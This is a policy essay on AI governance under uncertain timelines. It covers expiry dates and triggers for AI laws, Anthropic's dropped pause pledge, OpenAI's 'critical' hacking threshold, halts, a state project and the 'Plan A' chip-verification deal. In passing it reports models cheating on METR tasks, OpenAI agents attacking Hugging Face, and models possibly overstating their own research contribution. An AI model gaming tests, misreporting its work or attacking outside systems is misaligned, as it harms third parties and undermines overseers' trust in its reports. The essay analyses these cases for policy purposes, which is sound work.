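When a rule has an expiry date, its supporters have to persuade legislators to keep it. This doesn't guarantee that legislators will seriously reconsider the rule. The Patriot Act of 2001 put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent.

Useful laws can also expire by accident. An American law protecting companies that share information about cyberattacks had broad support, but it lapsed at the end of September 2025 because Congress couldn't agree on a spending bill that would have extended it, and Congress didn't revive it until November. An AI reporting law could also lapse during an unrelated budget dispute. Legislators can reduce this danger by setting an expiry date for a number in the law, such as a compute threshold, rather than the whole law, and stating what applies if nobody replaces that number.

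A scheduled review leaves the rule in force while officials reconsider it. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider each year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. This ensures regular review, but it doesn't set the standard of evidence that Kolt and colleagues found missing.

Companies can revise their own rules much faster than legislatures can. Anthropic issued three further versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026. A company can correct its policy within weeks, but it can also weaken it just as quickly.

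### One trigger in detail

Sarma and colleagues suggest several signs that long-timeline plans should be revised, one of which is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. A legislator would have to do a lot of drafting to use this sign, even though it sounds precise.

| Part of the trigger | What Sarma and colleagues propose | What a law would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Share of AI research substantially automated | Whether to count tasks, hours or money, and at which companies |
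| Who measures it | Mainly developers, using standard methods | Who checks their figures |
| Threshold | 50 percent | Why the response should begin there |
| Safety margin | None | Enough time to respond |
| Consequence | Revise plans that assume long timelines | Who must act, and by when |
| Expiry | None | When to replace the measure |

Suppose a laboratory's monthly work consists of 80 tasks that take a person one hour each and 20 tasks that take 20 hours each. If AI does all the short tasks and none of the long ones, it has automated 80 percent of the tasks but only 17 percent of the hours. The laboratory's lawyer would argue for counting hours because that gives the lower figure.

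Anthropic published a figure that looks similar in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It said that its Claude models, under human supervision, "led" less than 1 percent of its AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August. That seems to put the company about halfway to the 50 percent threshold.

But the two measures may count different things. A researcher might choose a question and leave Claude to do nearly all the work, which could count as substantial automation even if Claude didn't lead. Anthropic's index also covers only one company, while Sarma and colleagues refer to AI research in general. Winter and Bullock report that engineers at some laboratories said AI already wrote a significant majority of the code for the next generation of systems, so a trigger based on how much code AI writes might already have been met.

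Neither share shows directly whether research is getting faster. If experiments have to wait for chips, AI could do most of the work without speeding up research much. Anthropic's framework now uses a threshold based on pace. According to Williams and Freund, a model used to cross the threshold if it could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Now it must be able to compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one.

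Anthropic acknowledged that its own models produced the index's ratings. The models might overstate their own contribution or misjudge a supervisor's. The company currently faces no legal penalty for a high figure, which may even impress customers and investors. If a figure of 50 percent triggered strict regulation, Anthropic would have a strong reason to prefer a low figure. A government therefore can't assume that the company would apply the same standards after such a law passed.

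Sarma and colleagues still think developers are best placed to do the measuring, because outsiders would have to rely on indirect signs. They expect companies to be reluctant to share the results, partly for fear of regulation. An independent auditor could partly address these problems by rating a random sample of projects from the company's records and comparing those ratings with the company's own.

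The lack of a safety margin may be the biggest problem. Anthropic's index rose by about four points a month between February and August. At that rate it would reach 50 percent around February 2027. A government that needed a year to prepare would have had to start when the index was still near zero. The threshold would have to be much lower, or the response would have to be ready beforehand.

The measure could also go out of date. If AI runs thousands of cheap experiments that no person would have bothered with, its share of research rises even though it hasn't replaced any human work. An expiry date would force officials to decide whether the percentage was still useful.

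### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause development or release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 removed that pledge. Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

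The company also blamed slow government action and the need for safeguards that no developer could achieve alone. It cited a RAND study's assessment that protection against the most capable state hackers is currently impossible.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in 2025 and led the rewrite of the policy, describes another problem in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but the prospect of such a severe consequence made honest measurement harder.

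He thinks the policy worked better when it set a difficult but reachable target. Anthropic had to make its models resist attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons, and he believes the company achieved more than it would have without the policy. The later targets were so far out of reach that staff could either try solutions that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline didn't arrive soon.

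Williams and Freund think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they still prefer the change to keeping a promise the company wouldn't follow. The old policy already had an escape clause that let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, but the report needs outside review only if a model is extremely capable and the company has removed significant material from the report.

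This is good evidence that a voluntary promise to pause is fragile when competitors haven't made the same one. It is weaker evidence about a law that binds every developer, because such a law would remove much of the competitive reason to continue, though it wouldn't make the biology tests any clearer.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

In 2024, Karnofsky described OpenAI's framework as barring the company from further developing a model that remained at the "critical" level after safeguards. OpenAI revised the framework in 2025. The first major test of the threshold came in August 2026, when Reuters reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out critical hacking ability in its then-unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger security controls.

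OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it formally rated Astra at the critical level for hacking. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, but only a small group of testers could use its full hacking abilities.

OpenAI acted before it was certain that Astra had crossed the threshold, as a safety margin should require. It also gave something up by delaying. But its agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks earlier, so it might have taken some of these precautions without any threshold. Less than four weeks after first warning that Astra might be critical, OpenAI also decided for itself whether its safeguards were good enough, whereas a legal trigger would have required someone else to agree.

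### When the measurement itself is unclear

METR's time horizon for a model is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

The other sign Sarma and colleagues suggest is AI completing software projects that last several weeks. At 40 hours a week, 270 hours is almost seven weeks, while 11 hours is less than a day and a half. The same tests could therefore show that the trigger has been met or that it is still far off, depending on which figure is used. If time horizons double every four months, the two figures are about a year and a half of progress apart.

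METR had already warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the higher figure isn't a reliable estimate. Still, a law could have specified who measures, the threshold and the consequence, and its effect would have depended on an obscure scoring rule. Drafters should decide how to score cheating before a result depends on it. They might also treat frequent cheating as a warning in itself, since it is a reason to distrust the model's other test results.

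### Reassessment triggers and trip wires

Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit, concrete triggers for reassessing plans, but they also warn against treating their indicators as trip wires for automatic responses. They point out that no single milestone has caused a dramatic change in policy, even though AI has passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years. They also think people will argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and that the right response will depend on circumstances nobody can foresee.

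The two recommendations are consistent if a trigger only starts a review, in which officials must reconsider their assumptions but can then decide what to do. But the history of ignored milestones is weak evidence against automatic rules, because no law required a response to those milestones. It is at least as good a reason to doubt that officials will reassess anything unless they are required to.

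*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, proposes that developers honour the commitments people might have written in 2020. It lists conditions for a pause, including AI that appears deceptive or misaligned, and says models have now met or nearly met all of them. Sarma and colleagues could reply that a person in 2020 didn't know what deception by a chatbot would look like or how much harm it would do. But if every threshold looks less alarming once it is crossed, a review with no consequences may never lead to action.

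A law can make the review automatic while leaving most of the response open. An agency might have 60 days after the trigger occurs to publish a decision and its reasons. If it missed the deadline, a modest default would apply, such as an outside audit of the developers concerned. Officials would still decide whether to take drastic measures, but they couldn't ignore the trigger.

### When a conditional rule is better

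Whether a conditional rule is more robust than a fixed one depends on how well its trigger separates dangerous futures from safe ones. Suppose, with invented scores again, that a strict rule scores 60 if AI is dangerous and 50 if it isn't, while having no rule scores 0 and 100 respectively. A conditional rule scores the same as the strict rule if its trigger goes off in time, and the same as having no rule if it doesn't.

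| Chance the trigger goes off if AI is dangerous | Chance it goes off if AI is safe | Conditional rule is the best option when the chance of danger is |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | Between 17% and 77% |
| 40% | 20% | Between 29% and 53% |
| 20% | 20% | Never |

The best trigger should lead people who disagree widely about the danger to choose the same rule. A trigger is less likely to go off when it should if the company measures itself and fears the result. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous models but also produces more false alarms. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it.

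A trigger is most useful for burdensome measures such as licensing, which a government would regret imposing if AI turned out to be safe. Lighter duties such as incident reporting don't need one, because waiting for a warning sign spares developers little work and risks missing the danger. Karnofsky also notes that many different threats require the same safeguards, such as protecting model weights. A developer can start on those before anyone agrees which threat will arrive first.

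A conditional rule also works only when people disagree about whether AI will gain a certain ability but agree on what counts as having it and what safeguards it would require. They can then adopt the rule without settling the forecast, because the safeguards apply once tests show that a model has the ability. Without that agreement, the rule just postpones the argument until a developer has a product to release.

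*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (2024) describes a treaty that would let national AI safety institutes decide when AI is too close to loss of control. A reader objected that this left the crucial details for later. The institutes might well know more by then, but an American and a Chinese institute could still interpret the same test differently. A treaty that specified the test, who would run it and what result would require action would be harder to sign, but the negotiators would find out much sooner whether they agreed.

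## When is a robust policy not enough?

A robust policy can fail because it isn't ready in time. Sarma and colleagues concede that this could happen to many of their own recommendations if transformative AI arrives very soon. They see this as a reason to start immediately, beginning with whatever governments can do quickly. They also admit that no single reading of the evidence supports their whole agenda, so an official who is confident that transformative AI will arrive by 2029 has a reason to drop much of it.

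### What governments can finish in time

Past efforts and current estimates give a rough idea of how long preparations take. Scott Alexander's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) estimates that verification devices for monitoring data centres are one to two years away. Treaties can take longer, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that the START treaty on nuclear weapons, signed in 1991, took nine years.

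| Preparation | Comparable effort | AI in 2 years | AI in 5 years | AI in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed law | 1 year from SB 1047's veto to SB 53; over 6 years from the EU AI Act's proposal to its high-risk duties | A narrow law | Perhaps a broad law | A broad law, revised several times |
| Agency | The US testing centre has no permanent director after 3 years | Only by expanding an existing one | Probably ready | Ready |
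| Trained workforce | About 5 years for a doctorate | Only people who are already trained | The first graduates | Ready |
| Verification system | 1 to 2 years for devices, 9 for START | Perhaps devices, but no treaty | Possible if talks start now | Ready |

Daniel Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that his median forecast for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If he is right, the two-year column matters most, and a government that only builds capacity may have achieved little by then. Governments can move faster in an emergency, but only with the staff and systems they already have. That is one reason some people want governments to commit to a view of the future now.

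### Halting development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop work on the most advanced AI systems. MIRI's *Summary* of its proposal starts from the premise that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI using present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) describes a halt led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect.

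If the premise is right, expertise and testing can describe the danger but not remove it. Waiting also makes a halt harder, so the option to halt later loses value while governments keep it open. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* rejects merely preserving the option to halt, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not get much clearer before it is too late.

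Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would give up the American lead, risk exposing sensitive information and impose costs on industry and financial markets. A halt would do worst if ordinary engineering could have made advanced AI safe, because people would lose the benefits for years and gain nothing. A halt might also collapse. Alexander points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years and that the last major US–Russian arms treaty expired in 2026.

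### A state-run project

Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would take over AI development. He thought private companies were unfit to run it because no start-up could keep its secrets from Chinese spies and such a powerful technology needs a military-style chain of command. The case for a state project has three premises: superintelligence is only years away, the first country to build it will gain a decisive advantage, and the government will use its lead to improve safety.

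*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, describes some of the obstacles. Taiwan does most of the manufacturing and packaging of AI chips, so a project that used existing suppliers might install hardware sabotaged by China in its data centres. Many researchers at American AI companies are Chinese nationals, whom Beijing may be able to pressure through their families or finances. The report doesn't present these problems as a reason to abandon the project. But replacing suppliers and excluding researchers would take time, which is a serious drawback if superintelligence is close.

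A state project would do worst if China were close behind and AI were hard to make safe. China would probably respond with its own crash programme, and the United States would have no lead time to use for safety work. Success would also be dangerous if it gave one president control of a superintelligence.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government-led project continually assess whether it is on track to control systems smarter than people, and that it stay able to abandon rapid development. These measures would make the project safer, but officials who had spent hundreds of billions of dollars to beat China might not want to hear that it should stop.

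### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out "Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development together, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies keep developing AI under a shared limit on its abilities. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI reaches about the level of top human experts, then use those systems, under heavy guard, to work out how to make more capable ones safe.

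Plan A's supporters designed it to reduce risk, but it is a bet that superintelligence is near, that making it safe will take years, and that China would accept a deal because it is losing the race. Kokotajlo puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent, and the chance of catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it does. Axios' *First look* (2026) notes that the plan's writers know they face a gridlocked Congress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, says that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose anything like the plan.

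The plan also depends on finding the chips. Its writers think governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and governments could trace the rest through sales records. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more detailed estimate that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (with 80 percent confidence) if it began a year before the deal. The plan's writers disagreed among themselves about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

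Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Inspectors who rely on sales records may look for smuggled chips in the wrong country.

The percentages can also mislead. In the scenario, China has about 8 percent of the world's AI computing power before the deal, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. To hide 1.4 percent of the world's total, China would therefore have to hide more than a sixth of its own. Alexander reports an estimate that a covert project with 1.5 percent of the world's chips would still need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

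A secret project couldn't easily use ordinary phones and computers instead of AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the largest successful training run on scattered machines reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model. Training one frontier model this way would take an estimated 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. A much more efficient algorithm could change that, which is why one reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to restrict the spread of AI research as well as chips.

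### If the deal breaks down

Forethought's main criticism concerns what would happen if the agreement collapsed. Plan A holds back software but lets the world's computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes AI systems about five times faster at improving themselves. If the deal failed in 2033, improvement that would have taken a year without the added computing power could take two weeks (5 × 5 = 25 times faster). In 2040, it could take less than a day.

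The plan would make new computing power easy to destroy. The United States would build data centres in Mongolia and China would build them in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its homeland. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out such an attack, since retaliation would leave both countries without most of their economies.

Opinions of Plan A depend on how dangerous people think AI already is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 70 percent without the plan, 15 percent with the plan if the deal holds, and 90 percent with the plan if the deal fails. The plan then reduces the danger if the deal has more than about a 27 percent chance of holding. If someone else puts the three figures at 10, 2 and 50 percent, the deal needs more than about an 83 percent chance of holding for the plan to reduce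 the danger. Plan A does worst in a future where AI would have improved gradually without it and the deal fails after the chips have accumulated.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan has no actual decision procedures. Governments that could see every data centre might still disagree about when to raise the limit on AI's abilities.

### Planning for the futures where action matters most

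People can support a bet on a particular future without thinking that future is likely. The reader who wanted to restrict AI research called this "playing to our outs", a card player's term for focusing on the cards that could still win the game. On this view, a government should weight each future by its probability times how much the government could improve it.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving early and an 80 percent chance of arriving late. One programme could improve the early future by 30 points, and another could improve the late future by 5. Their expected gains are 6 points (0.2 × 30) and 4 points (0.8 × 5), so the programme for the early future deserves more money even though that future is less likely.

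The government still shouldn't spend everything on the early future, because it would fund the best projects first and later ones would achieve less. If benefits grow with the square root of spending, the best share for the early future is:

6² / (6² + 4²) = 69 percent

The weakness is the figure of 30 points. If someone claims that action in the early future matters ten times as much, that future's share rises to 99.6 percent. Nobody can check such a claim in advance, so someone with a vivid enough story about one future can use it to justify neglecting all the others.

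Ord distinguishes hedging against early AI from betting on it. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year shouldn't act as though it won't, but shouldn't close every school for good either. Ord also says that if AI takes longer than expected, people who warned about it may lose their influence. A bet on early AI can therefore make it harder for a government to win public support if AI comes late. Reserving some money for every credible future limits this damage.

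### Can anyone tell whether a policy helps?

All of these calculations assume that people know whether a policy does good or harm. The philosopher Hilary Greaves examined this assumption in *Cluelessness* (2016). Even a trivial act, such as delaying a driver, can change which children are born and so affect the distant future. Greaves thought people could usually ignore such effects, because they have no more reason to expect good ones from one choice than from another. Choices are harder when people have specific reasons to expect large effects, both good and bad, and no agreed way to weigh them.

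Several measures called robust may do either good or harm. Government expertise could produce careful rules, but it could also convince generals that AI will decide the next war. Safety research could prevent a disaster, but it could also make AI easier to sell and bring more powerful systems sooner. Suppose a measure improves the long-run future by 10 points if the hopeful account is right and worsens it by 8 points if the harmful one is. It helps on balance only if the hopeful account has more than a 44 percent chance of being right. If reasonable estimates of that chance run from 30 to 60 percent, nobody can say whether the measure is better than doing nothing. Bostrom's advice to look for robustly positive measures therefore works only if people can recognise one.

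Greaves's problem means that "robust" should refer to a stated period and a stated set of futures. A government can be fairly confident that offline copies of hospital records will protect patients over the next ten years, but it has much less reason for confidence about how a national AI agency will affect the next century. For measures like the agency, officials can at least follow Collingridge's advice and prefer those whose harmful effects would show up early and be easy to reverse. The problem is not a reason to choose the bets or inaction instead, since a halt or a state project would change history in ways that are at least as hard to foresee, and doing nothing has unknown effects too.

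### Combining bets

A set of policies can be robust even if each policy in it is a bet. A farmer who plants one crop that grows well in wet summers and another that grows well in dry ones will get some harvest either way. The earlier split between one-year research grants and doctorates worked the same way.

This requires policies that a government can adopt in part and that don't undermine one another. The three large proposals don't meet these conditions, because a government can't halt development while running a crash programme, and a secret state project can't publish its research as Plan A requires.

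A partial version may also be worse than none. Mowshowitz quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, as saying that Plan A is reasonably robust to partial or poor implementation because verification and transparency help a lot by themselves. Forethought's criticism suggests an exception. A government that slowed software but let chips accumulate, with no reliable way to destroy them, would lack the part meant to make the rest safe. Forethought would start by limiting chips and letting software improve slowly, because a government can add chips later much more easily than it can destroy them.

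Preparations for the three proposals are easier to combine than the proposals themselves. All three need secure data centres and officials who can judge what a model can do. The halt and Plan A also need a record of where the chips are and a way to verify how people use them. Kokotajlo's list of smaller steps includes chip tracking, whistleblower protection and government expertise. An undecided government could begin with these preparations and choose between the larger proposals later, provided advanced AI has not arrived by then.

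But the preparations and the bets compete for some resources:

- **Money:** Plan A's first verification hardware would cost billions of dollars. One billion would fund the US testing centre at its current budget for a century.
- **Time:** Few engineers understand both chip security and AI, and those who build verification devices can't also test models. Legislators have limited time too.
- **Political support:** A modest reporting law may let politicians claim they have dealt with AI. On the other hand, a reporting law may lose votes if people see it as a step towards a halt.

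### The agenda for the new Congress

*The Congress that could decide AI*, by Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, sets out what he wants from the Congress that meets in January 2027. Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republicans in the House.

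Wiblin therefore starts with measures that might win support from both parties, such as protecting model weights from theft, tightening export controls, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents to Congress. He would put money for the testing centre into a bill the president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. Committees could also question company staff under oath, for example about embarrassing unpublished safety tests.

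The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published 23 recommendations in August 2026, many of them for Congress. They include making it possible to build data centres in America and using the dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which presents the same list, also calls for AI companies to report publicly how far they have automated their research.

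The table sorts these proposals, along with one of Kokotajlo's.

| Proposal | Robust measure or bet? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection and incident reports | Robust | Useful even for ordinary accidents |
| Money for the testing centre | Robust | Useful on most timelines if the testers are independent |
| Hearings under oath | Robust | Quick and cheap |
| Publishing data on automated AI research | Robust | Helps people see whether progress is speeding up |
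| Preparing verification with China | Robust | Wastes little if nobody needs it |
| Securing model weights | Mostly robust | Becomes a bet if companies must stop training until they succeed |
| "Kill switches" for AI systems | Depends on the design | Keep an option open, but officials or hackers could misuse them |
| Stricter export controls | Bet | Need a lasting lead that the leader uses for safety |
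| More data centres | Bet | Lose money if AI investment collapses, and could speed up a race |
| Limiting research to 20 percent of a company's computing power | Bet | Costly if AI is easy to make safe |

Not every policy on the IFP list is therefore "low-regret". New data centres may be a good investment, but they could go unused if progress stalls, and a country that wants the option of a halt may regret having built them.

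Wiblin doesn't think the measures that could pass now are enough. He wants to slow AI development while models are around human level, so that companies have time to test them and check their work. Slowing down is also a bet, because it gives up benefits if AI is already easy to control. He doubts that Congress could override a veto of such a law without another shock at least as alarming as the attack on Hugging Face.

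He expects that after a shock, many more legislators will get involved, most of them knowing little about AI, and campaigners will rally around the slogan "ban superintelligence". The slogan doesn't specify which training runs to stop or who would inspect the data centres. Congressional staff could draft bills now for a slowdown, a halt and a state project, so that legislators could compare their costs before a crisis.
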